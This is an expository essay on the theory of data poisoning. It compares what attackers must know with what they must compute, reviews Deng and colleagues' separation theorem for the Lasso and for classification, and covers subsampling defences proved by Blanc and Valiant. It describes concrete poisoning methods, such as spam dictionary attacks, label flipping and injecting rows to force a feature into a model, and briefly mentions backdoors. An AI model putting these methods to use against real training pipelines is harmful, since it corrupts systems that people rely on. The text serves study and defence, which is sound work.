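# What a data poisoning attacker must know and what it must compute

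## What does a poisoning attacker need, and how is each need measured?

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone changes part of the training data to make the resulting model worse. The training set is a collection of examples, usually with labels. A learning algorithm, or learner, uses the training set to produce a model, which then assigns labels to new examples. In a spam filter, the examples are old emails, the labels are "spam" and "legitimate", and the model sorts new mail. Many filters retrain on the messages they receive, so an outsider can add to the training set by sending email.

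In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source filter. They made it useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a note to the SpamBayes mailing list, described the attack as loading spam with huge dictionaries. After training on such messages, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

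An attacker's budget is the number of training examples it may change, written k or given as a share of the training set. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, describe three ways to change the training set: injecting new examples, eliminating existing ones, or replacing existing ones with the attacker's own. A spammer can normally only inject. Deng and colleagues cap k itself, whereas Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, cap the expected number of changes, so a single run of their attack may exceed the cap. Deng and colleagues also limit the size of each injected example, because one point with unbounded values could outweigh all the honest data.

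Some attackers want to raise the model's overall error, the share of new examples it labels wrongly. In a targeted attack, the attacker cares about one chosen test point, such as a competitor's bid that the attacker wants the filter to keep from the victim. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated both kinds, and their targeted attacks, which they called "focused", stopped victims from receiving specific emails. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, adds backdoor attacks, in which the model errs on inputs that contain a pattern chosen by the attacker.

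### Knowledge and computing time

The dictionary attack needs very little besides its budget. The sender does not have to read the victim's mail, and a word list takes no effort to compute. An attacker who wants the most damaging changes to a particular training set, however, has to know that set and search for those changes. If the set holds 1,000 messages and the attacker can flip the labels of ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. Trying them all would take about eight billion years, even if the attacker could retrain the filter a million times a second.

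In a 2021 NeurIPS paper, Deng and colleagues distinguish the information an attacker needs to succeed, which they call the attack's "information complexity", from the computational resources it must use. The term is unrelated to the quantity of the same name in communication complexity. The paper focuses on information, and its main theorem shows that there is a learning problem on which an attacker that has seen the training data does better than any attacker that knows only the distribution the data came from.

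The question about computation is older. In 2018, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked whether learners could be safe against attackers with limited computing power, even when damaging changes to the data certainly exist. Their answer was discouraging for defenders across a wide range of attack goals. They credit papers from 2017 and 2018 with considering computational limits earlier. Those papers studied "p-tampering", where the attacker gets the chance to change each incoming training example with independent probability p.

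The two needs suggest different defences, and evidence for one defence is not evidence for the other. If the attacker must see the data, the defender can hide it. Deng and colleagues give the example of several parties who train a model jointly under a cryptographic protocol, each seeing only its own records. They liken the unseen draw of training examples to secret randomness in cryptography, since the attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution completely and still not know which examples were drawn. If the obstacle is computation, the defender could in principle publish everything and rely on the attacker being unable to work out how to use it.

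A single piece of notation covers both. Fix the learner, the data distribution, the size of the training set and the attacker's goal. Let V be the attacker's view, that is, everything it knows when it chooses its changes. Let T be its running time and k its budget. Then

Succ(V, T, k) is the highest probability with which any attacker can reach the goal, given view V, running time at most T and at most k changes.

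Deng and colleagues write Adv(A, G) for the probability that an attacker A wins a game G. The probability is over the random draw of the training set and any random choices by the learner and the attacker. Succ is the highest such probability among attackers under the same limits. In their result on classification, they score the attacker by the poisoned model's error rate instead of by a win or a loss. The notation still works if we read Succ as an expected error.

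A richer view, more time or a larger budget never lowers Succ, because the attacker can ignore what it knows, stop early or leave some of its budget unused. Where Succ stays level as the view or the time grows, something else is limiting the attacker. Succ(V, T, 0) can be above zero, since a learner can fail with no one interfering. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody begin with a learner that already fails with some constant probability, and ask how far an attacker can raise that probability.

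A clean comparison changes one of the three and holds the other two fixed. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) varies knowledge and holds budget fixed in a related problem, where a server counts triangles in a social network from reports that users have deliberately made noisy. Its full-knowledge and partial-knowledge attackers have the same poisoning budget and reporting permissions, so a difference in damage does not come from a larger budget.

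### What the attacker sees

Running time can be measured in computational steps, but the field has no accepted numerical scale for information complexity, so papers don't report how many bits about the training set an attack requires. They instead compare fixed views, typically by showing that Succ is high under one view and low under another with the same budget. The usual views, from most to least informed, are as follows.

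1. The sample, the distribution and the learner. A data-aware attacker sees the clean training set before it chooses its changes. Against the spam filter, it holds a copy of every message in the training set.
2. A share of the sample. The attacker sees some of the training messages, perhaps because it has broken into a few mailboxes, and must guess at the rest.
3. The sample so far. An online attacker sees training examples as they arrive and must decide on each before it sees the next.
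4. The distribution only. A data-oblivious attacker knows the learner and knows what sort of mail the victim receives and how often, but not which messages ended up in the training set.
5. Neither the sample nor the distribution. This is the blind attacker, which Deng and colleagues trace to work by Beatson and colleagues in 2016.

Statisticians say "adaptive" for data-aware and "oblivious" for data-oblivious, with a slightly different formal model.

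Deng and colleagues define the difference between data-aware and data-oblivious attackers with a cryptography-style game. In the oblivious version, the attacker knows the learner and the distribution and submits k poisoned examples. A challenger then draws n clean examples from the distribution, adds the poisoned ones, and runs the learner. The attacker wins if the result is bad in the agreed sense. In the data-aware version, the challenger draws the clean examples first and shows them to the attacker, who then chooses the poisoned ones. The learner, distribution and budget are the same in both versions, so any difference in the attacker's success is due to knowing the clean examples.

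The order of the list is only approximate in the middle. An online attacker eventually sees every example, but it must make its early decisions without the later ones. An attacker with half the sample sees fewer examples but sees them all before acting, so neither attacker has all the information the other has. Similarly, an attacker that sees a twentieth of the sample ranks above the data-oblivious one only if it also knows the distribution. Deng and colleagues claim only that online attackers lie somewhere between oblivious and aware ones.

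The share of the sample that the attacker knows is the closest thing to a scale for measuring knowledge. Deng and colleagues varied it from 0 to 100% in steps of five. But the same percentage helped the attacker much more on some datasets than on others, so percentages can't be compared across datasets. The share also doesn't measure knowledge of the distribution or the learner. Even a definition such as "the least informed view at which Succ passes one half" might not pick out a single view, because two views could both qualify without either containing the other.

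*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls an attacker "omniscient" if it knows either the exact training data or the exact distribution, two cases that Deng and colleagues separate. The paper contrasts this attacker with one that knows only aggregate facts, such as a bound on the size of the inputs.

Theoretical work often assumes that the attacker knows the learner, while applied work treats the learner as one more thing the attacker must find out. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) divides what an attacker may know into four items: the training data, the features (the measured properties that represent each example), the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker has all four. A limited-knowledge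 attacker lacks some, and two cases are standard. In the first, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the data, so it gathers surrogate data from a similar source and uses that to estimate the parameters. In the second, it knows the data but not the algorithm, so it trains a surrogate learner in the hope that poison made for the surrogate will also harm the real target.

Muñoz-González and colleagues include two different attackers in the surrogate-learner case. One does not know the learning algorithm. The other knows it but cannot solve the optimisation problem that the best attack requires, so it uses an easier model. In terms of Succ, the first has a poor view V, while the second has a rich view V but too little time T. Both count as "limited knowledge". This does little harm in practical testing, since both attackers do the same thing. But it confuses the question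 of what an attacker needs, because an experiment with surrogate learners cannot by itself show which of the two shortages it has measured.

The label "limited knowledge" is broad in other ways too. The attacker in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) knows the training data, the features, the model and the objective. The paper classes this knowledge as limited because the attacker does not know which defence the victim uses. If the defence counts as part of the learner, which seems the natural reading, this attacker is data-aware with partial knowledge of the learner. The attacker in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) knows nothing about the learning process, can only change labels, and targets one test point.

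Cinà and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, and black-box if it works through a surrogate or through queries to the model. They also consider whether the attacker knows in advance the test examples it wants the model to get wrong, which earlier schemes had left out and which they found crucial for some attacks to work at all. The strongest current version of white-box knowledge is in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), where the attacker knows the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and the parameter values at every training step. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is arranged by goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, but has no separate heading for computing time.

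### What the attacker computes

Computer scientists usually call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. This convention is crude, since an algorithm whose running time grows as the tenth power is polynomial but useless in practice. But it does exclude brute-force search over label flips. If the attacker can flip the labels of 1% of the training messages, the number of ways to choose those messages grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

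For some problems, no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Some of these problems have solutions that are quick to check. For example, an attacker might ask whether ten or fewer label flips can make the filter block a given email. Any proposed set of flips can be checked by making them, training the filter once, and seeing whether it blocks the email. Yes-or-no problems whose solutions can be checked quickly in this way form the class NP. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would yield one for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and few expect one. NP-hard problems are at least this hard, and include problems that ask for the best solution instead of a yes or no. Cinà and colleagues describe choosing the best labels to flip as NP-hard, and note that researchers have turned to heuristics for that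 reason. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so a particular training set may still be easy to poison. A good set of flips may also do nearly as much damage as the best one.

An existence result proves that a damaging change to the data exists without giving a feasible way to find it. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody set out to improve on an existence result by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, which showed that changing on the order of √m of the m training examples is enough to make a bad outcome nearly certain, provided that outcome already had some small constant probability. But the attacker needs exponential time and must have the whole training sequence in advance. Such results are often called "information theoretic", which means only that the theorem puts no limit on computing time (T is infinite). The term is misleading next to "information complexity" because it doesn't describe how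 much the attacker knows.

Many attacks need only oracle access to the learner, which means the attacker can run it on training sets of its choice and examine the results, but can't see its internal workings. In Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attack, the attacker has oracle access to the learner, to the rule that gives the correct labels, and to a sampler that returns fresh examples from the distribution. Oracle access involves both knowledge and computation. With enough samples, the attacker could approximate the distribution as closely as it liked, but each call to the sampler takes time, so an attacker with time for only a few calls knows the distribution only approximately.

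T measures only the attacker's computing time. Much of robust statistics is about the learner's time instead, and looks for a learner that can recover a good estimate from already corrupt data in polynomial time. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody single out work from 2016 by Diakonikolas and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues, who found polynomial-time methods whose error does not depend on the number of dimensions in the data. Other papers prove that robust learning is infeasible for certain classes of algorithm. Neither kind of result measures how long the attacker must compute, because a corruption that is very hard for a learner to undo might have taken the attacker almost no time to compute.

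A slow learner can slow the attack too. An attacker that tests candidate changes by retraining must run the learner once per test, and in the optimisation problem of Muñoz-González and colleagues, training the model is a subproblem of the attacker's problem. But if the learner runs in polynomial time, a polynomial number of tests still takes polynomial time, so the learner's slowness alone does not make the attack infeasible.

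## Is an attacker who has seen the training data stronger than one who knows only its distribution?

In at least one standard learning task, an attacker who has seen the training data can succeed almost every time where one who knows only its distribution would almost always fail. Deng and colleagues proved this for feature selection, where the learner must find which of many measured properties affect an outcome. For example, a hospital might have the activity of thousands of genes and a severity score for each of 300 patients, and want to know which genes make the disease worse. Deng and colleagues imagine a drug company that wants an irrelevant feature to look important so that it can advertise a particular medicine.

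### How the Lasso selects features

The learner in the theorem is the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. Write the clean data as a table X with n rows (patients) and d columns (features), and the outcomes as a list Y of n numbers. The assumed model is Y = Xθ* + W, where W is random noise and θ* is a list of d weights, nearly all of them zero. The few features with non-zero weights are the relevant ones. The Lasso estimates θ* by finding the weights θ that minimise

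‖Y − Xθ‖₂² + 2λ‖θ‖₁.

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and the analyst chooses its size, λ. The selected features are those with a non-zero weight, and a larger λ keeps more features out.

The data-oblivious attacker submits its k poison rows before the challenger draws the n clean rows, and the data-aware attacker submits its k poison rows after seeing the clean ones. The absolute values of the entries in each poison row must sum to at most 1. The challenger then runs the Lasso once on the clean rows and once on the clean and poisoned rows together. The attacker wins if the two runs select different sets of features.

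Whether the Lasso selects an irrelevant feature j depends on α_j, the sum over all rows of the fitted model's error on the row times the value of feature j in that row. If feature j has weight zero, giving it a little weight lowers the squared error at a rate of 2|α_j| and raises the penalty at a rate of 2λ, so the Lasso leaves the feature out as long as |α_j| is below λ. For an irrelevant feature, α_j is zero on average, but in any particular sample |α_j| is larger for some irrelevant features than for others by chance.

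To push one feature over the threshold λ, the attacker injects k rows with a 1 in column j, zeros in all other columns, and an outcome of +1 or −1 to match the sign of α_j. Each row adds 1 to |α_j|, so the feature is selected once k exceeds λ − |α_j|. With λ = 100, a gene whose α_j is 70 needs 31 rows, and a gene whose α_j is 5 needs 96.

### The separation theorem

Theorem 3.1, the paper's main result, is about Gaussian data. Given a low probability ε₁ and a high probability ε₂, Deng and colleagues choose the penalty and the number of features so that no data-oblivious attacker, who knows only the distribution, wins with probability above ε₁, while a data-aware attacker, who has also seen the sample, wins with probability at least ε₂ on the same budget.

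The proof uses two properties. A feature is k-unstable in a given training set if the Lasso leaves it out on the clean data but some set of k poison rows would bring it in. A distribution is (k, ε)-resilient if every fixed set of k poison rows, chosen before the sample, changes the selected features with probability at most ε. Both properties can hold at once because the poison rows that work can differ from sample to sample, so most samples can have an unstable feature even though no single set of rows works on most of them. A data-aware attacker can then look for the unstable feature and add the rows that bring it in. A data-oblivious attacker must choose the rows before the sample is drawn, so they work with probability at most ε. Choosing them at random does not help, because the success rate of a random choice is an average over fixed ones.

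Deng and colleagues then show that Gaussian data can have both properties. The irrelevant columns are independent of everything else, so we can fix the poison, the outcomes and the relevant columns, and draw the irrelevant columns last. Each α_j is then Gaussian with mean zero. Every irrelevant feature has a small chance of landing within k of the threshold, and with enough features one of them almost certainly does, but an attacker can tell which one only by seeing the sample.

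Suppose there are 5,000 independent irrelevant features and each has a 0.001 chance of being within reach. The chance that at least one is within reach is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.993, and that is the data-aware attacker's success rate. A data-oblivious attacker who bets on one feature wins with probability 0.001. It does half as well if it also has to guess the sign of α_j. (Deng and colleagues describe their attack as oblivious once the feature is chosen, but the attacker needs the clean data to compute that sign.)

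In this problem, an attacker is limited by what it knows about the data, and computing time hardly matters. The cap on the data-oblivious attacker holds however long it computes. The data-aware attacker needs only to run the Lasso once and then calculate α_j for each feature, which takes one pass over the table.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof has a gap, though a repairable one. Deng and colleagues bound the data-oblivious attacker's chance of winning by

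2 exp(−(λ − 2k)² / (2(n + k)σ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the irrelevant features. The number of features does not appear in this bound. But if there are enough of them, some irrelevant feature will pass the threshold by chance with no poison at all, and others will sit so close to it that almost any disturbance changes the selection. The supporting lemma is sound only if the clean run selects no irrelevant feature. The number of features must therefore be large enough that one is probably within reach of k rows, and small enough that none is likely to get in unaided.

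The illustration meets both conditions. With α_j measured in standard deviations, a chance of 0.001 corresponds to |α_j| above 3.29. If the poison can move α_j by 2, then λ is 5.29, and the chance that any of the 5,000 features exceeds λ without the poison is about 0.0006. So the theorem's conclusion still holds, at least in this idealised case.

The advantage of seeing the data can also be measured in budget. To win half the time, the data-aware attacker needs enough rows to move α_j by about 1.5, while the data-oblivious attacker needs enough to move it by 5.29. Seeing the data therefore cuts the required budget by a factor of about three and a half, a much less dramatic difference than 0.993 against 0.001, although both comparisons describe the same situation.

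Seeing the sample helps the attacker only at intermediate budgets. For small budgets, Deng and colleagues cite a 2013 theorem by Thakurta and Smith. If n is large compared with s log d + s⁴k², where s is the number of relevant features, then with probability at least 3/4 no k rows with bounded entries can change the Lasso's selection, even if the attacker has seen everything. Once the budget reaches about 2λ rows, an attacker can add any irrelevant feature without seeing the sample, because α_j cannot start below −λ.

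The advantage of seeing the data also matters only if the attacker doesn't care which feature gets in. The data-aware attacker does well because it can choose among 5,000 candidates. An attacker who wants one particular feature has a single candidate, and can learn from the data the right sign and whether the attack will work. Its chance of success is 0.001, against 0.0005 for the data-oblivious attacker. The drug company in the paper's example seems to want one particular feature, presumably the one that sells its medicine. Deng and colleagues define targeted versions of the game, but the theorem is about the untargeted one.

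Because the absolute values in each row must add up to at most 1, a data-oblivious attacker that targets more features has to push each of them less hard. It does much better to use the whole allowance on one feature. If it splits the allowance between two, each has to start above 4.29 standard deviations instead of 3.29, and the chance for each falls from 0.001 to about 0.00002.

Now suppose the rule limits only the largest entry. The data-oblivious attacker can then put a 1 in every irrelevant column at once, with zeros in the relevant columns and an outcome of +1. This raises every irrelevant α_j by the full amount. The attack succeeds if any feature was within reach on the positive side, which happens with probability about 0.92, so this attacker does almost as well as one who has seen the training data.

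The paper is inconsistent about which limit applies. The games limit the sum of the absolute values (the ℓ₁ norm), while the definitions of unstable features and resilient distributions limit the largest entry (the ℓ∞ norm). The theorem about the attack uses a third measure, the square root of the sum of squares. An earlier version of the paper states that the separation works only under the ℓ₁ limit and leaves the ℓ∞ case open, and the argument makes sense only under the ℓ₁ limit. Even then, the limit in the games, as written, covers the outcome as well as the features, so a row with a feature value of 1 and an outcome of 1 exceeds it. Halving both values fixes this, but each row then contributes a quarter as much, so the attacker needs four times as many rows.

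That earlier version proved the separation using data with one deliberately vulnerable column. It treated Gaussian data as unsuitable because both kinds of attacker need roughly on the order of √n rows. The construction adds λ − k clean rows that push one otherwise empty column to within k of the threshold, then shuffles the columns. A data-aware attacker finds that column in time proportional to the number of features, while a data-oblivious attacker succeeds with probability at most about 4/(d − s). The gap between their budgets can be much wider than in the Gaussian version, because k can be far below λ. But the data-oblivious attacker is missing the position of one column, and one could argue that an attacker who fully knows the distribution should know that too. The Gaussian version is the better test of the question because all its irrelevant features have the same distribution, so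 the missing information is in the sample alone.

If data-aware attackers are strictly stronger than data-oblivious ones on this problem, then online attackers must be stronger than data-oblivious attackers, weaker than data-aware ones, or both. Deng and colleagues do not determine which.

### What part of the sample is worth

Most real attackers have some but not all of the training set. To test such cases, Deng and colleagues ran the attack on synthetic data with 300 rows and 500,000 Gaussian features. The attack improved gradually as the attacker's share of the training data grew, and it worked much better with all of the data than with none, as the theorem predicts.

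The experiments also used real data, whose features need not be independent or Gaussian. SMK and TOX are biological datasets with few samples and thousands of features, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. Here too, data-oblivious attacks could be much weaker than data-aware ones. The value of partial knowledge depended on how noisy the dataset was. In some cases, an attacker who knew 20% of the data did hardly better than one who knew none.

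A simple calculation suggests why a fifth of the data can help an attacker so little. It assumes 500,000 independent features, as in the synthetic experiment, and an attacker who picks the feature that looks easiest in the rows it holds. The budget is set so that an attacker with all the rows wins about 97% of the time. With the same budget, an attacker with four fifths of the rows wins less than 40% of the time, one with half wins about 7%, and one with a fifth wins about 0.5%. The feature that looks easiest in part of the sample usually does so because of chance variation in those rows, which the remaining rows don't share.

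Partial knowledge looks more useful when measured by the average number of poison rows the attacker needs. In the same calculation, an attacker with a fifth of the training rows gets about 45% of the reduction that full knowledge would bring, because the benefit grows with the square root of the share known. Whether a leak of 20% is serious therefore depends on whether the attacker can add more poison rows or is limited to just enough for the full-knowledge attack.

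### Does the same gap appear in classification?

Adding a feature to a regression model is an unusual goal for a poisoner. Most work on poisoning is about raising a classifier's error rate, and Deng and colleagues give two further theorems on that, with proof sketches. The examples are points in the plane, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and a randomly oriented line through the origin separates the two classes. The learner picks the line that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set, which is called empirical risk minimisation. The attacker may inject ε times as many points as there are in the clean data.

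By Theorem A.2, a data-aware attacker can raise the error to order ε, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points, while the other attacker in the comparison can raise it only to order ε². The data-aware attacker first fits a line to the n clean points. It then rotates this line to get a new one that disagrees with the old one on just under εn of those points, and puts all its poison on the old line with the opposite labels. The new line now makes slightly fewer mistakes than the old one, so the learner selects it. With 1,000 clean points and 100 poisoned ones, the error can approach 10%.

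An attacker who has not seen the sample must place its poison points before it knows where the true line is. A poison point can do harm only if it lies close to that line, and a random line passes close to any given point with probability of order ε. So only about ε²n of the εn poison points can do harm. The proof's bound is 2ε², which is 2% for the same budget of ε = 0.1.

The second attacker, in Theorem A.2, knows where the points tend to fall and how the learner works, but it has not seen the sample and does not know which points belong to which class. In the proof, it chooses its poison before the true line is drawn, and the result is an average over all possible lines. An attacker who knew the distribution of labelled examples would know the line, because the line determines the labels. The attacker in Theorem A.2 is therefore closer to a blind attacker than to the data-oblivious attacker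 of the feature-selection theorem.

An attacker who knows only the distribution can do nearly as much damage as one who has seen the training data. Suppose the attacker knows the true line but none of the 1,000 training points. It chooses a second line, rotated so that 8% of the distribution lies between the two, and puts its 100 poison points just inside that second line with the wrong labels. About 80 clean points will lie between the lines, give or take nine, so the learner makes fewer training errors by fitting the 100 poison points and misclassifying the clean ones. The attack works about 99% of the time and leaves the learner with an error of around 8%. That error is of order ε, as it is when the attacker has seen the data.

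The accompanying experiment has the same problem, because it measures the value of knowing the labelling rule rather than seeing the training data. Deng and colleagues drew 1,000 points, tried poison budgets from 0 to 20% in steps of 1%, and repeated the test 20 times. Their simulated attacker without the sample repeated one random point with a random label, scattered random points that all had the same label, or scattered random points with a separate random label for each. None of these attacks had a consistent effect on the error, while the data-aware attack raised it in proportion to the budget. But the formula for the data-aware attacker's poison uses only the true line and the budget, so a data-oblivious attacker who knows the distribution could have carried out the same attack.

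This also makes the gap easy for an attacker to close in practice, because a line in the plane is simple to learn. Even if the victim's sample were kept secret, an attacker with 1,000 labelled examples of their own from the same source could locate the line with an error of roughly 0.1%.

Deletion is a better case for the separation. In Theorem A.3, the attacker removes a share ε of the training set. A data-aware attacker removes all the points in a thin wedge next to the true line, so the learner can't tell where in the wedge the line runs, and its error is about ε/2 on average. A data-oblivious attacker must choose which examples to delete by their position in the list. Since the examples are independent draws, every position is equally good, and knowing the distribution doesn't help the attacker choose. The learner is left with a slightly smaller random sample.

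However, the theorem's bound for this case is too strong. It states that the data-oblivious attacker causes only an exponentially small error, but the proof gives an error of order 1/((1 − ε)n), about what one would expect from any learner with (1 − ε)n examples. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.1, the attacker who has seen the data causes an error of roughly 5%, against 0.1% for the oblivious attacker, which is still a large gap. The gap depends on the attacker being unable to delete examples by rule. An attacker who could install a filter that drops every example of a certain kind could empty the same wedge using knowledge of the distribution, without reading the data.

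### Keeping the training data secret

The theorem gives defenders a reason to hide the training set. Deng and colleagues suggest designing learners to resist only data-oblivious attackers wherever secrecy is practical, as in joint training under a cryptographic protocol. Such a learner could offer stronger guarantees than one that must resist an attacker who knows everything. They also see a new motive for privacy. Organisations that train models often treat privacy as a burden they accept for the benefit of the people in the data, and reduce it when it lowers accuracy. If secrecy also protects the model from poisoning, these organisations have their own reason to accept some loss of accuracy.

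Security engineers distrust defences that depend on the attacker not knowing how a system works, which they call "security through obscurity". Deng and colleagues argue that their defence is different because its only secret is the random draw of examples, which serves as a cipher's key does.

The comparison with a key is fair for the theorem but weaker in practice. Unlike a key, a training set is large, hard to replace, and not something its owner can generate at random. In joint training, each participant also already holds part of it. If five hospitals pool equal shares of data and one of them is malicious, the attacker already has 20% of the data. The experiments suggest that this may not help the attacker much, but also that it depends on the dataset. Publishing the trained model, however, does not necessarily reveal the training data. When the Lasso selects only the relevant features,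 it gives every irrelevant feature a coefficient of zero, which does not show how close that feature came to the selection threshold.

Differential privacy is a separate idea, despite the name. A differentially private learner adds randomness so that changing one training example has little effect on the distribution of its output. This limits what a few poisoned examples can do, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker has seen the whole training set or chosen all of it. The defence comes from the learner's insensitivity to individual examples. Deng and colleagues propose to leave the learner as it is and hide the examples, so their protection ends if the data leak. (Changing the learner so that it trains on a random subsample is another possible remedy.)

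Keeping the training set secret would hinder some existing attacks more than others. Deng and colleagues sort the main families of attack by what the attacker has to see. Attacks that optimise the poison against the resulting model and attacks that estimate how each training example influences the final error both rely heavily on the training set. Feature-collision attacks, which place poison near a chosen test point so that the model misclassifies it, usually don't require the training set. Label flipping requires it if the attacker picks the most damaging labels to flip, but not if the attacker flips labels at random. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model by exchanging updates, the attacker sees the updates in each round and so learns more about the training process than an ordinary poisoner would.

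This sorting describes how people have built attacks so far, but an attack designed around the victim's data might work almost as well with similar data from elsewhere. Similar data are enough in the example of the line in the plane, but not for the Lasso, because fresh data from the same distribution contain different accidental correlations. Keeping the training data secret protects a learner only to the extent that the attack exploits accidental patterns like these.

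## Can a different learner remove the advantage of seeing the data?

A learner can remove almost all of the advantage by collecting far more data than it needs and training on a small random part of it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) proves this for a broad family of attacks, including adding, deleting, replacing and relabelling examples. The proof puts no limit on the attacker's computing time, so the result is only about what the attacker knows. However, it requires more extra data than a learner could collect in practice.

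### Two attackers with the same budget

Blanc and Valiant use a cost function ρ to describe an attack, where ρ(x, y) is the cost of changing example x into example y. Leaving an example unchanged has zero cost, and a forbidden change has infinite cost. The attacker's cost, averaged over all examples in the sample, can be at most 1. If every replacement has a cost of 1/η, the attacker can replace at most a share η of the sample. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, each replacement has a cost of 10 and the total cost can be at most 1,000, so the attacker can replace at most 100 examples.

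Other attacks need only a different cost function. For an attacker who can only relabel, changing a label has cost 1/η and any other change has infinite cost. For an attacker who deletes examples, turning an example into a blank has cost 1/η. For an attacker who injects examples, a share η of the places in the training set start out blank, and filling them has zero cost.

The data-aware attacker (the "adaptive adversary") sees the clean sample S and turns it into any S′ that satisfies

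(1/n) Σ ρ(Sᵢ, S′ᵢ) ≤ 1.

The data-oblivious attacker (the "oblivious adversary") must decide in advance what to do with every possible example, and its expected cost per example must be at most 1. Its choices change the true distribution D into a new distribution D′, and the learner receives n independent draws from D′. Against the spam filter, the attacker could relabel every legitimate message that mentions an invoice, if those messages make up at most a fraction η of the mail.

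This data-oblivious attacker has slightly less control than Deng and colleagues' attacker, which injects a fixed set of points. Suppose the training set has 1,000 places and η = 0.1. Deng and colleagues' attacker adds exactly 100 points and can choose them as a group, for instance 50 of one kind and 50 of another. The distribution-shifting attacker chooses only the distribution of the poison, so each point is drawn independently and the number of poison points is random, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 9.5.

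For injection, Blanc and Valiant show that this difference hardly matters once the learner subsamples. Their Theorem 11 compares four attackers: one that shifts the distribution, one that injects a fixed set, one that sees only earlier examples, and one that sees the whole sample. The best success rates of all four are within a small tolerance of one another. The third is an online attacker, so for learners that subsample, the theorem answers the question Deng and colleagues left open about how online attackers compare with other attackers.

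### Training on a random subsample

Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, first asked whether the two attackers are equivalent in general. They answered yes for statistical query algorithms, which use averages of the data instead of individual examples. Each average, such as the share of messages that are spam and contain a certain word, is correct to within some tolerance. An attacker with budget share η can move such an average by at most η, whether or not it has seen the sample, and chance deviations in a large sample are too small to add much. These algorithms therefore need no modification. Blanc and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, every statistical algorithm then proved robust to adversarial noise could be written in this form.

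Other learners do need to be modified, and Blanc and colleagues give a simple example. A program receives a list of fair coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, the number of heads varies by about 50 either way, so the program answers "yes" about 1% of the time. A data-oblivious attacker who can change 0.5% of the tosses can make the coin slightly unfair, but the answer is still "yes" about 1% of the time. A data-aware attacker counts the heads, changes at most 50 tosses to reach the nearest multiple of 100, and gets a "yes" every time.

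The subsampling filter removes this advantage. The learner requests m examples instead of n, lets the attacker corrupt them, and then trains on n of them chosen at random. In the coin example, suppose the program requests a hundred million tosses and counts the heads in a random 10,000. The attacker can still adjust the total, but the number of heads in the subsample varies by about 50 whatever the attacker does, so the program again answers "yes" about 1% of the time. More generally, an attacker who exploits a chance pattern in the data must exploit a pattern of the whole sample, and most of that pattern disappears in a small random subsample.

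Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling works against injection for every learner, and conjectured that it works against all reasonable kinds of corruption. They concentrated on subsampling because if some learner can match the original learner's performance using m corrupted examples, then subsampling from about m² examples also matches it.

Blanc and Valiant, in a paper first circulated in 2024, proved the general case. Take any learner that uses n examples, and let the new learner run it on a random n out of m. For any yes-or-no test of the learner's output, such as whether the model misclassifies a certain email, consider the highest probability with which an attacker can bring about a "yes". This probability for a data-aware attacker against the new learner differs by at most ε from that for a data-oblivious attacker against the original one, provided that m is of order

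n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴.

Here d is the degree of the cost function, which is the largest number of options the attacker has for a single example, including leaving it unchanged. For deletion, d is 2 because the attacker either keeps an example or removes it. For label flipping, d is also 2 when there are two classes.

### Why a random subsample is enough

Half of the proof is easy, because a data-aware attacker can roughly imitate a data-oblivious one by applying the same rule to the examples it sees. The rule would exceed the budget in some samples, but Blanc and Valiant show that a small correction fixes this.

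The hard half is to show that a data-oblivious attacker can match a data-aware one after subsampling. A single shifted distribution cannot always imitate the data-aware attacker, even for coin tosses. Suppose the attacker may change up to half the tosses of a fair coin. A data-aware attacker can turn all the tosses into whichever side came up more often. A subsample of two tosses is then always two heads or two tails, each half the time. No single coin gives this result, because independent tosses that can land either way will sometimes differ.

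The data-oblivious attacker can still get the same result by tossing its own coin to choose between "always heads" and "always tails". Its success rate is the average of the two options' success rates, so the better option alone does at least as well. The proof shows that such a mixture of shifted distributions always exists, at least approximately.

To find the mixture, suppose we reveal k of the m corrupted examples, chosen at random. In the coin example, one revealed toss determines all the others, which leaves a coin that always lands the same way. In general, the pinning lemma shows that for a suitable k, the n examples in the subsample are nearly independent once we know the revealed ones. This is because an attacker with d options per example can create only limited dependence, about ln d per example on average, and each further revealed example removes some of it.

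Independence alone is not enough, because the data-oblivious attacker must also be able to afford the resulting distribution. If we revealed all m examples, the subsample would be nearly a set of independent draws from a fixed list of m examples. An attacker working from a distribution with billions of possible examples could not shift it that far. The number of revealed examples therefore has to be large enough for independence and small enough for affordability. Apart from constants and a smaller term, the two errors are

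n √(ln d / k) and n √(k ln d / m).

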